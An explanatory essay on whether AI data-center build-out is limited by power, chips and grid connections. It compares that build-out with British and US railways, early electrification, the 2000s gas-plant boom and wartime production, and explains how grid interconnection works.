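# Power, chips and data-center bottlenecks: does AI face the physical limits that paced railways and electrification?

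## What would it mean for AI to hit a physical limit?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialized chips, housed by the hundreds of thousands in data centers, which are groups of buildings that supply the chips with electricity and remove their heat. Their computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to progress in AI, and developers now want more of it than chipmakers, builders and electric utilities can deliver on time. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy supply, contrasted the speed of AI with that of the physical systems it depends on. Some observers take this contrast to mean that AI will grow no faster than railways and power grids did. Others expect money and political support to remove the obstacles. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises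 because people use the word "limit" for several different things.

### What developers are building

Developers need compute to train a model, which means adjusting it against huge amounts of data until it performs well, and then to run it for users. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes about 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). Companies use many times that amount again on experiments and on models they never release. Once a model is in use, a chatbot reply takes roughly 10^14 operations, and an agent working through a long task uses far more. Models trained with more compute have so far tended to be better, and developers have increased the amount they use to train the largest language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute.

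One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data-center rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans can't easily remove that much heat, so most new sites pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, transfer the heat to water, and release it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers.

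Electricity comes in through a substation, where transformers step the high voltage of the transmission lines down to a level the site can use. Power may come from the grid, on-site generators (usually gas turbines), or both, with diesel generators as backup. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, even developers who start with their own power plant almost always connect to the grid eventually, so they still need a substation. Developers also need land, a few thousand construction workers, and local permits, typically for building, water and air quality. The diesel generators alone are normally enough to require the air permit. The industry measures data centers in megawatts rather than floor area, which the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, attributes to the amount of power that so many chips in one place need.

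The Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle data center in northern Indiana shows how chips, power and capital combine at one site. Amazon owns the chips, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses satellite images, permits and press reports to estimate that in October 2026 the site had about 818,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak computing speed). It also estimates that the computing equipment had 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power capacity and that the capital cost was $39.3 billion. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first and says such power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

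Contractors began clearing the land in February 2024. Seven buildings were running sixteen months later, in June 2025, four more by December, and another five by March 2026. The next two had finished roofs by around January 2026 but then had to wait for machinery. Epoch AI normally allows five months from a finished roof to operation, but satellite images in June still showed incomplete generators and cooling equipment around the two buildings, so it moved its estimate to October. Fourteen further buildings should bring the site to about 1.75 million H100-equivalents in early 2028.

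Amazon has spoken of an $11 billion investment in St. Joseph County, where New Carlisle lies, but that figure probably leaves out most of the chips. Epoch AI assumes that each gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of computing equipment costs $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. Amazon's figure is close to the construction share alone.

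### Why the slowest input sets the date

Each of these parts has a lead time, the wait between ordering or applying for something and having it in use. Kauf's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a set of IEA slides, puts six bottlenecks on a timeline that runs to six years: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips, and advanced packaging (which joins processor and memory into one AI chip). Typical lead times for most of the chain appear in Epoch AI's essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), the newsletter *The IEA Weighs in*, which summarizes the agency's 2026 findings, and press reports by Quartz (2026) and BusinessGhana (*Data centers now attract more investment than finding new oil supplies*).

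| Input | Typical lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, in tens of thousands | about 6 months | Epoch AI |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Data center building | 1–2 years; up to 3 for the largest | Epoch AI |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | about 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Large power transformer | about 2.5 years | Quartz |
| New chip factory | 4–5 years | Epoch AI |
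| Gas turbine | 5 years, at worst 7 | *The IEA Weighs in*; Quartz |
| New transmission line | 5–10 years | Quartz |
| Grid connection | up to 10 years in northern Virginia | BusinessGhana |

A data center can't open until the last necessary part arrives. Suppose a developer orders everything in January 2027. The chips come in mid-2027, the building is ready in January 2029, the transformers arrive that summer, and the gas turbines arrive in January 2032. Paying extra to get the chips sooner would not bring the opening forward, because the turbines are the bottleneck. The chips would already be sitting in storage for four and a half years, going out of date.

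Developers order the slow items first, sometimes before they have chosen a site, so a turbine ordered in 2024 doesn't delay a project in 2029. They also look for substitutes. A site that can use either a grid connection or its own turbines waits only for whichever comes first. The lead times in the table are therefore the delays developers risk if they start late and have no alternative, and real delays are often shorter.

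### Late, slower or capped

People who say that AI is running into physical limits may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that projects are late. Supporting it requires comparing the dates developers announced with the dates their sites opened. The IEA has forecast that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data-center capacity planned worldwide by 2030. Abandoned announcements are poorer evidence. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build only half of the proposals above 100 MW and that half of those will reach their planned power, leaving about a quarter of the announced total in active use. With so many unrealized proposals included, the announced total doesn't show how late the serious projects are.

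A physical limit could also mean that compute grows more slowly than it otherwise would. If every project in the world opened exactly one year late, total compute would reach each level a year later but still grow at the same rate. Growth slows if suppliers can't raise their output fast enough, or if delays lengthen as projects get bigger. Epoch AI argues the second in its essay on lead times, estimating that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. OpenAI's stock of compute was then growing about 2.2-fold a year, a pace that would have made it worth a trillion dollars around 2030. The lengthening delays would move that date to about 2035, which implies growth of roughly 1.5-fold a year. This is partly because investors want to see what one step earns before they pay for the next, and longer building times make them wait longer to find out. Epoch AI allows that the effect could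 be half as large.

It is hard to show that a physical limit has slowed AI's growth, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have grown without it. Growth can also fall because demand has cooled or lenders have become more cautious. Falling growth would be stronger evidence of a limit if order backlogs and prices were rising for a particular input. The IEA expects data centers' electricity use to roughly double between 2025 and 2030. It thinks bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely, but that electricity use could follow a higher path after 2030 as investment relieves them.

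The strongest claim is that compute meets a ceiling, a level that nobody can pass for a long time at any price. Evidence for this would have to show the output of some essential input staying flat for years while buyers bid up its price and found no substitute. Long lead times aren't enough, because they only measure how long buyers wait for more. 404 Media, a technology news site, has called it "physically and economically impossible" to build power infrastructure fast enough for AI data centers, which is a claim about the rate of construction rather than a ceiling. Ostrovsky raises a better candidate. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, while a frontier training run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade. But developers could link several data centers by fiber-optic cable and train one model across them, in which case the plant's size would limit a single site but not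 total compute.

### The argument from earlier infrastructure

The comparison with railways and electrification adds a specific prediction about pace. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Physical construction set the pace at which railways and electrification spread.
2. Growth in AI depends on compute, and compute now depends on construction of the same kind: power plants, transmission lines, substations and factories.
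3. Neither money nor political will can make that construction go much faster than it went before.
4. AI will therefore grow at about the pace of railways and electrification.

Step 1 is a historical claim, and it is wrong if finance, demand or law held the railways back more than laying track did. People who think capital can overcome the limit mostly dispute step 3. Ostrovsky gives their main reason, which is that energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. His example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. People who think the limit is real respond that xAI did this in 2024, before turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. With a five-year queue for turbines, a rich buyer may still get them sooner, but other buyers then have to wait longer.

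Step 4 also has a gap, even if every earlier step is right. AI still accounts for only a few percent of US electricity use, so its use can double several times on a grid that is barely growing, provided AI developers outbid other customers or use idle capacity. The railways had no comparable existing network to draw on. Step 2 is also weaker than it looks if developers can get more computing from each new power plant than from the last.

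### Power, compute and the several kinds of gigawatt

How much more they get is a matter of arithmetic. Power use equals compute divided by computing per watt, so, with each growth rate written as a yearly multiple:

growth in power use = growth in compute ÷ growth in computing per watt

Recent records fit the identity well. Since 2024, the largest amount of compute at a single site has doubled every seven months and the largest power capacity every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Compute has therefore grown about 3.3-fold a year and power about 2.3-fold, which implies about 40% more computing per watt each year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the same rate for AI hardware in general. The match is partly luck, because different sites hold the two records. New Carlisle leads on power, while Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, leads on compute, with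 1.11 million H100-equivalents on only 946 MW, according to Epoch AI.

So even if the power available to AI stopped growing, compute could still grow by up to 1.4-fold a year as owners replaced old chips with new ones. That would still be a severe slowdown.

The identity works only if power means the same thing on both sides, but published figures often differ in what they include. For every gigawatt that the chips alone can draw, Epoch AI estimates 1.53 GW for the complete servers, 1.74 GW for all computing equipment, and 2.44 GW for the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW, while Epoch AI published a figure of about 30 GW the same month. Both figures are based on the same sales data, but the larger one multiplies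 the chips' rated power by 2.5 to include the rest of the site.

New Carlisle's power figures are also easy to misread, because some cover the whole site and others only the computing equipment. An older Epoch AI summary lists the site at 1.1 GW, 700,000 H100-equivalents and $35 billion. The newer figure of 1,037 MW seems to show that the site has shrunk, but it counts only computing equipment. The 1.1 GW almost certainly covers the whole site as of March 2026, when computing equipment accounted for 910 MW and Epoch AI's usual allowance for an Amazon site would have added a fifth. With the same allowance, the current whole-site figure is about 1.24 GW. The 2.2 GW that DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives for the finished campus also looks like a whole-site figure, while Epoch AI's projection of 1,925 MW covers only the computing equipment.

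These figures are all capacities, and data centers typically average 60–80% of capacity. Energy agencies more often publish annual consumption. The IEA's figure of 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 equals an average of 55 GW, and it covers all data centers worldwide, including the many that do no AI work.

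## What set the pace of railways and electrification?

The argument from earlier infrastructure assumes that physical construction limited how fast railways and electrification spread. If it did, builders should have worked for years near the maximum that labor, iron and land allowed, while investors and customers waited for more. If money, law or demand set the pace, building should have surged and collapsed as those changed. Delays in construction also need to be separated from delays in use, because people may take decades to get much out of a power station built in two years.

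### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Over the next five sessions, Parliament authorized nearly 10,000 more in a speculative boom known as the Railway Mania. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives yearly figures for miles authorized, miles in service, railway investment and gross domestic product (GDP). The miles opened and shares of GDP below are calculated from those figures.

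| Year | Miles authorized | Miles opened | Investment (£ million) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 105 | 4.8 | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 805 | 104 | 5.0 | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 293 | 13.1 | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 595 | 30.0 | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 909 | 43.9 | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 371 | 1,400 | 33.1 | 5.7% |

A railway company needed an act of Parliament because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. It had to submit its plans by the end of November, and if it got through the hearings, it usually had its act by the following August. Construction started about a year later and took several years. The 112-mile London and Birmingham Railway, a trunk line of the 1830s, took five years to build. Some lines were built faster, such as the Trent Valley Railway, which Parliament authorized in 1845 and which opened in June 1847, according to Odlyzko (2016).

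Railways took time to build, so authorizations peaked in 1846, spending in 1847 and openings in 1848. But the pace of building could rise sharply. Companies opened thirteen times as many miles in 1848 as in 1844, although laborers did almost all the work by hand. Land was less of an obstacle than the number of landowners in Parliament might suggest, because by the mid-1840s most of them had decided that a railway raised the value of their property. Engineers were scarce for a time, and in the autumn of 1845 promoters were waking engineering students at night to recruit them.

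Costs ended up about 50% above the estimates, but this is weak evidence that the companies had bid up the price of scarce labor and iron. The lines authorized in the 1830s had overrun by at least as much, from about £50 million to £75 million, when the companies were building on a much smaller scale. Engineers seem to have habitually underestimated costs.

The slowdown after 1848 is harder to explain by a physical limit. Companies short only of workers or rails would have kept building at the 1848 rate until they finished, but openings fell to 687 miles in 1849 and 269 in 1851, with thousands of authorized miles still unbuilt. Odlyzko estimates that about 60% of almost 12,000 authorized miles had been built by 1852, but that total appears to include the 2,000 miles already open in 1843. Without them, his figures give about 54%.

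Investors had instead found out what the lines would earn. The promoters' official forecasts promised profits of about 7% of capital. On top of the cost overrun, running the trains took half of revenue where the forecasts had allowed 40%, and revenue came in 30–40% below forecast. Using the middle of that range:

return = 7% × (0.65 ÷ 1.5) × (0.50 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 2.5%

The first bracket divides the revenue shortfall by the cost overrun, and the second compares the share of revenue left after running costs with the share promised. British government bonds paid close to 3% at the time, with much less risk.

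Financial trouble didn't stop railway building at once. Britain's financial system nearly collapsed in the autumn of 1847, and many people blamed this partly on the money going into railways. Yet railway investment was still 5.7% of GDP the next year, and even in 1850 it was higher than in any year before 1845. Shareholders had already paid so much that finishing a poor line looked better than abandoning it.

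Trains ran on the new lines as soon as the track was ready, but there wasn't enough traffic. Revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848 and did not regain its earlier level until 1856. Investors had set out to build a network of more than 20,000 miles in about six years, but Britain took many decades to reach that size.

Large speculative build-outs did not always end this way. *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) describes how the railway mania of the 1830s made money for its investors, even though it absorbed capital comparable, as a share of GDP, to about $2 trillion in the United States of 2010. The network grew tenfold between 1833 and 1843, and much of that growth came during a depression. According to Odlyzko, a mania in the 1860s was about as large in money terms as that of the 1840s. British builders could evidently build quickly again whenever investors would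 fund them.

### American railways after 1850

The United States had about 9,000 miles of railway in 1850, 31,000 in 1860, 93,000 in 1880 and 164,000 in 1890. The network doubled in just under six years during the 1850s and about every ten years over the whole period. Private investors supplied practically all the capital for railways in Britain, but American governments helped finance construction, often with land grants that companies could sell or borrow against.

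The first transcontinental line shows both kinds of delay. Congress chartered it in 1862, during the Civil War, but the Union Pacific, building from the east, had laid only about 40 miles of track by the end of 1865. The war had taken men and iron, and private investors had held back even after Congress doubled the land grant in 1864. The Union Pacific and the Central Pacific then laid nearly 1,700 miles in less than three and a half years and met in Utah in May 1869. Rock set the pace on one stretch, the granite of the Sierra Nevada, where the Central Pacific's workers advanced a foot or two a day at each tunnel face and more capital would not have sped them up much.

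Nationally, railway construction followed the credit cycle. American companies built more than 7,000 miles in 1871 but fewer than 2,000 in 1875, after the financial panic of 1873. In 1887 they built about 13,000. The labor and iron for a faster pace existed in 1875, since the companies had used more of both four years earlier.

The share of national income that went into building US railroads is uncertain. The investment commentary *Railroads, Engines, Chips, and AI* puts US railroad stocks and bonds at $1.8 billion in 1860 and $10.6 billion in 1897. The increase averages about $240 million a year, or perhaps 2–3% of national income. Companies sometimes issued securities for more than they had spent on track, so construction spending may have averaged less than this. In boom years it must have been well above the average.

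### How the power systems grew

In 1882, Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street central station in New York, which generated electricity for many customers. It opened less than two years after the company that built it was formed. According to energy analyst Warren Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, US utilities had 0.09 GW of generating capacity in 1889, 1.2 GW in 1902 and 29.8 GW in 1929. From 1902 to 1929, capacity doubled every 5.8 years on average.

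Many users generated their own electricity rather than wait for the utilities. In 1907, railroads, mines, farms and service businesses together owned slightly more generating capacity than the utilities did, and manufacturers owned about half as much as the utilities. The utilities did not own more than all industrial owners combined until after about 1914.

Much of the usual explanation of how these systems grew comes from the historian Thomas Hughes, whose *Networks of Power* (1983) compared electrification in several countries. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarizes his concept of a "reverse salient", a component that lags behind the rest of a system and holds it back. Inventors and companies concentrate on that component until they fix it, and then another one lags. His examples include generators, transformers and motors. A reverse salient resembles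 a bottleneck, but Hughes applied the term to laws and organizations as well as machines.

Hughes's chapter *The System Must Be First* describes how Samuel Insull, who ran the main Chicago utility from 1892, dealt with one such obstacle after another. His engineers replaced piston steam engines with steam turbines, which fit much more generating capacity into one station. A station of that size needed more customers than its district held, so Insull used his political influence to enlarge the company's franchise, the area it had permission to serve. He also argued for state rather than city regulation, which let the system expand past the city limits. Growth and a reputation for good management let him borrow at lower interest rates, which lowered the cost of his electricity.

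Customers mattered because most of the cost of electricity was the cost of equipment, which the company had to pay for whether or not anyone was using it:

capital cost per kilowatt-hour = yearly capital charge per kilowatt ÷ (8,760 × load factor)

A kilowatt of capacity can produce at most 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, and the load factor is the fraction it actually produces. If each kilowatt of equipment costs $20 a year in interest and depreciation, that adds 1.14 cents to each kilowatt-hour at a load factor of 20%, but only 0.57 cents at 40%. Insull therefore looked for customers who used power at different times of day, such as factories, streetcars and homes, and cut prices to get them. On this account, capacity growth depended on demand growth at least as much as the reverse.

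London had access to the same machines as Chicago and Berlin, but it ended up with many small stations scattered across the city, while they had a few large ones. Local councils and parishes could grant or refuse permission, and some had already invested in gas lighting or small electric plants. The engineer Charles Merz backed a 1905 bill to bring order to London's supply, but it failed in Parliament. In *Managing Change*, Hughes follows Merz through a wartime committee, a weak law in 1919 and another committee in 1924 before Parliament agreed in 1926 to build the Grid, a national transmission system. Engineers had most of it running within about seven years. *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (American Heritage, 2025), an interview with Hughes, gives a similar account of Victorian England, where small-town councils halted electrification for years.

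In Bavaria, Oskar von Miller, an engineer who sat in the upper house of parliament, had plans for a regional power system ready by 1918, and a new government put him in charge of building it in 1919. Power from an Alpine lake reached the transmission lines in 1924, after five years of construction in a country that had just lost a war. The British delay was about four times as long and mostly political.

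Growth in US generating capacity nearly stopped during the Great Depression. Utilities had 34.4 GW in 1932 and 35.6 GW in 1937, according to Devine's figures. Manufacturers could still make turbines, and there were plenty of unemployed workers, but few utilities needed another power plant.

### Why factories gained so little at first

Power stations spread quickly, but the benefits to industry came late. A factory first used an electric motor to drive machinery in about 1883. Devine's tables and approximate figures for homes and farms show how unevenly use grew afterwards.

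| Around | Utility capacity (GW) | Electric share of factory drive | Homes with electricity | Farms with electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.9 | 5% | 3% | almost none |
| 1910 | 5.2 (1912) | 25% | 16% (1912) | very few |
| 1920 | 12.7 | 53% | 35% | 2% |
| 1930 | 29.8 | 78% | 68% | 10% |
| 1940 | 38.8 | 86% | 79% | about a third |

The system that electric motors replaced helps explain why their benefits took so long to arrive. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical factory of the 1880s. A steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that ran the length of each ceiling. Belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter countershafts and from there to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a broken line shaft could stop a whole floor. Machines had to stand in rows parallel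 to the shafts, even when another layout would have suited the order of the work better.

The first electric factories kept all of this and replaced only the engine. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and shafts. This gave the owners cheap water power from some distance away but did not change the factory floor.

In the 1890s some companies moved to group drive, in which a motor turned a short shaft for a small group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors this way. Managers could shut down one department without stopping the others, and they could lay out a new building with wings in any direction. Coal use typically fell by 20–25%, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving barely changed the price of the goods.

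The bigger gain came with unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work. With the belts gone, they could run cranes overhead, let in more light, and extend a building without rehanging the shafts. Factories reported 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. But unit drive was expensive to install, because the motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of a group-drive motor for the same machines. A group-drive motor only had to meet the group's average load, plus a margin, because the machines rarely all ran at full power together.

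Engineers were already arguing for unit drive by 1904, but it became the usual method only after World War I. Toolmakers first had to redesign their machines to take a motor, and they were still doing so in the late 1920s. Factory owners also had little reason to scrap a plant that still worked, as the economist Paul David pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the paper that *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* revisits. Unit drive therefore spread mainly through new buildings and fast-growing industries.

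The supply of power also played some part. In 1909, manufacturers generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity on site, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57%. Large companies could build their own plants if the utility was slow or expensive, so the construction of power systems did not delay the ones that began electrifying in the 1890s. It did delay small workshops, which usually could not build a plant and in many cases could not use motors until utility power arrived.

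The productivity figures fit this history. Output per hour in US manufacturing rose 12% between 1909 and 1919 and 72% over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the 1920s. It is hard to say how much of this came from unit drive, because nobody surveyed how many factories used each system, and Devine relies on engineers' reports and the timing. Large companies were also getting better at managing the flow of materials. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that new limits on immigration raised wages, which gave owners a reason to reorganize around fewer and better-trained workers. These explanations are compatible, and in all of them the delay arose inside the factory rather than at the power station.

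Farms waited for a different reason, most likely financing. The same poles and wires had served towns for decades and reached most town houses by 1930, but a mile of rural line might serve only two or three customers, and utilities doubted that farmers would buy enough power to pay for it. In 1935 the federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration, which made low-interest loans to farmer-owned cooperatives. Standard designs cut the cost of a line from perhaps $1,500–2,000 a mile to under $1,000. The share of farms with electricity rose from about 11% in 1935 to a third in 1940 and nearly 80% in 1950.

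### Two faster build-outs

The American gas-plant boom of the early 2000s is the closest thing to a modern test of how fast a power industry can build. Developers nearly doubled US gas-fired capacity in five years, from roughly 195 GW at the end of 1999 to around 370 GW at the end of 2004. Capacity grew by about 25 GW in 2000, 30 GW in 2001, 60 GW in 2002, 45 GW in 2003 and 15 GW in 2004.

Several things made this possible. Reforms in the 1990s had opened wholesale electricity markets to independent companies, which could build plants without having their own retail customers. Gas was cheap when they made their plans, and lenders would finance a plant on its expected sales. The plants were fairly standard and took about two years to build. Many avoided a long wait for new pipelines and transmission lines because they could be built near existing ones. Turbines became scarce around 2000, and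 buyers reserved places in the factories years ahead, but the manufacturers expanded production and delivered the turbines.

The boom ended because developers had built too much. Wholesale prices fell, gas became more expensive, and the collapse of the energy trader Enron in late 2001 frightened lenders. Plants already under construction kept capacity additions high for another two years. NRG and Mirant, two of the large independent generators, filed for bankruptcy in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005. Turbine manufacturers had increased output quickly under pressure, but they learned how badly an expansion could turn out when orders collapsed and left them with factories they didn't need.

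US industry expanded even faster in World War II. It produced about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Aircraft output doubled every year on average, and this understates the growth because the aircraft were getting heavier. Shipyards built roughly 1 million deadweight tons of merchant ships in 1941, 8 million in 1942 and 19 million in 1943.

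The government could do things that no private buyer can. It paid for factories and leased them to companies, stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and later that year began allocating steel, copper and aluminum among military programs. Military spending rose from about 2% of GDP in 1940 to more than 35% in 1943 and 1944. The economy also started with a lot of slack, since around one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940.

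Even so, new factories took time. Ford broke ground on the Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in April 1941, completed its first bomber about seventeen months later, and didn't reach one an hour until 1944. Shortages moved from machine tools to metals and then to labor as each one eased. The expansion ended in 1945, when the government no longer needed the weapons and canceled the contracts.

Wartime mobilization is weaker evidence about power supply. Devine's figures show that US utility capacity grew only 16% in five years, from 45.0 GW in 1942 to 52.3 GW in 1947. The factories ran largely on power plants that the Depression had left underused, so utilities could generate about 60% more electricity in 1944 than in 1940 with roughly a quarter more capacity. The war therefore shows how fast a government can expand manufacturing when it gives up other production, but not that a power grid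 can expand at the same speed.

### Yardsticks for a build-out

The table compares these cases on common measures, but the growth figures for railways, utilities, factory motors and gas plants cover the total in service, while the aircraft figure covers yearly output, which can rise much faster. The shares of national income for the American cases are approximate. The utilities share assumes investment of about $0.8 billion a year in the late 1920s, and the gas plant share assumes a cost of $550 per kilowatt. The wartime share covers all military spending, not just aircraft.

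| Build-out | Doubling time | Share of national income | Lead time | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1843–50 | 4.1 years | 7.3% at the 1847 peak | 2–5 years from approval to opening | Finance, once traffic disappointed investors |
| US railways, 1850–90 | 9.6 years; 5.7 in the 1850s | 2–3% on average, 1860–97 | 7 years for the first transcontinental line | Finance; terrain and labor on some routes |
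| US electric utilities, 1902–29 | 5.8 years | Just under 1% in the late 1920s | Under 2 years for Pearl Street; 5 for Bavaria's regional system | Demand and the size of the area a utility could serve |
| US factory motors, 1899–1929 | 4.9 years | No good estimate | About 40 years from first use to general unit drive | Redesign of factories and machines |
| US gas plants, 1999–2004 | 5.4 years | 0.3% at the 2002 peak | About 2 years to build, plus any wait for a turbine | Turbines at first, then demand and credit |
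| US military aircraft, 1940–44 | 1 year | More than 35% at the peak | 17 months to a new plant's first bomber; about 3 years to full output | Machine tools, then metals, then labor |

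## Why does connecting a data center to the grid take years?

In the early 2000s, developers could often build gas plants beside power lines with spare capacity. *Queued Up*, a yearly survey from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), found that the median time between asking to connect and starting commercial operation rose from 22 months for American power plants finished in 2008 to 55 months for those finished in 2024. Data centers need the same lines and substations but apply through a separate process. Good national figures on their waits are scarce.

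### How a power plant joins the grid

Electricity spreads across all the available lines, so a new power plant can overload a line two counties away. Before a plant connects, engineers add it to a computer model of the network and calculate how much power would flow on every line. They repeat the calculation with each major line or generator out of service in turn, because the grid has to keep working if any one of them fails.

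Suppose a new 500 MW plant would send 30% of its output over a line rated at 1,000 MW, and the line would already carry 900 MW if its neighbor failed:

flow after the failure = 900 + 0.30 × 500 = 1,050 MW

The line would be 50 MW over its rating, so the plant has to wait for an upgrade, such as heavier wire, a bigger transformer or a second line. A data center drawing 500 MW can cause the same problem, because it also changes the flow on the lines around it. Engineers also check voltages, short-circuit currents and whether the grid stays stable after a disturbance.

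PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, describes PJM's process for connecting power plants in *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). The developer files a request, and PJM studies it in three phases with a cluster of other requests. After each phase, the developer sees which grid upgrades it would need, how long they would take and its share of the cost, and decides whether to continue. Developers who stay to the end sign an interconnection agreement, which sets the costs and operating terms. The local transmission owner then builds the upgrades while the developer builds the plant.

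PJM charges power plants the full cost of any grid upgrade that wouldn't be needed without them, and divides it according to how much each plant adds to the overload. If one plant adds 150 MW to an overloaded line and another adds 50 MW, the first pays three-quarters. If the first plant then drops out, PJM has to redo part of the study, because the line may no longer need an upgrade or the second plant may have to pay for all of it. Of the 2024 dropouts whose stage Rand and colleagues could identify, more than a third left during the last study or later.

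Studies account for only part of the wait. The median time from signed agreement to operation rose from 11 months for plants finished in 2007 to 35 months for plants finished in 2024. After signing, developers look for buyers, permits and equipment, or wait for transmission work. This 35-month stage alone is longer than the whole process took in 2008.

The laboratory's July 2026 edition, as summarized by the American Public Power Association, puts the median wait for recent plants above five years. Advanced Energy United (2026), an industry association, gives a wait of 20 months for 2005 and 60 months for 2025. The wait may have started to fall, since Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median of 4.8 years for the first half of 2026. These medians depend heavily on which regions supply dates. Texas made up more than half of the 2024 sample and connects plants faster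 than most regions, so the typical wait elsewhere was probably longer than 55 months.

### What the queue contains

At the end of 2023, the US interconnection queue held nearly 2,600 GW, all of it proposed power plants and storage. People sometimes quote this figure as data-center demand, but the whole country's peak demand is only about 760 GW. The queue had shrunk to 2,061 GW by the end of 2025, including 773 GW of solar, 749 GW of storage, 253 GW of gas and 220 GW of wind. By June 2026 it was 1,919 GW.

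Developers will never build most of this capacity. By the end of 2025, 13% of the capacity that entered the queue between 2000 and 2020 was running, and developers had withdrawn 75%. They withdraw more than 40% of capacity even after signing an agreement. Many requests were speculative from the start. A place in the queue used to be cheap, and the study was often the only way to learn what a connection would cost, so a developer could file several requests for one plant and keep the best. Each extra request gave the engineers more to study and made the results less reliable for everyone else.

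FERC tried to fix this with Order 2023, which told grid operators to study projects in clusters and prioritize those most ready to build. Developers now have to pay larger deposits and show that they control 90% of the site before they apply, and operators face penalties for late studies. Developers withdrew 733 GW in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi, and California's queue fell from 363 GW to 182 GW in three years, according to S&P Global (2026). The queue therefore shrank mostly because weak projects left. Signed agreements are better evidence of progress, and the California and Texas operators each signed agreements for more than 30 GW in 2025.

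### How a data center joins the grid

A data center in PJM's region applies to the local utility for a connection, and each utility has its own forms, studies and requirements. The utility works out what its lines and substations need, then tells PJM about the new demand. PJM then studies the effect on the wider network. When FERC reviewed these rules in June 2026, PJM had no study procedure specifically for large users.

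| Step | Power plant in PJM | Data center in PJM |
|---|---|---|
| Request | To PJM, in a shared queue | To the local utility, under its own rules |
| Study | By PJM, in three phases | By the utility for local lines, then by PJM |
| List of upgrades | In PJM's study results | In the utility's local plan or PJM's regional plan |
| Cost of upgrades | The plant pays for what it causes | Largely shared among customers in the zone or region |
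| Agreement | Interconnection agreement | Service agreement through the utility |
| Construction | Transmission owner builds upgrades | Transmission owner builds upgrades |
| Start | Tests, then commercial operation | Energization, often in stages |

Much of the political trouble comes from how the costs of grid upgrades are divided. If a data center needs a local upgrade, the utility normally spreads the cost over everyone in its zone. For large regional lines, PJM divides half the cost by each zone's share of peak demand and half by how much each zone uses the line. Some states and utilities have special rates for large users, but wholesale customers told FERC that these rates don't fully protect them.

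Transmission upgrades are a small expense for an AI developer. Buckeye, a power cooperative in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's Virginia zone, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment. That is about $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or a few percent of what the data centers and their chips would cost. A developer that paid the whole bill could still have to wait for permits, equipment and construction. A site that needs a new transmission line will usually wait longer than one that needs only a substation.

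It is hard to say how long a typical data center waits. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives a wait of more than 55 months for users above 200 MW, but this figure appears to be for power plants. Rand and colleagues found a median wait of 56 months for plants of that size, and their data include no data centers.

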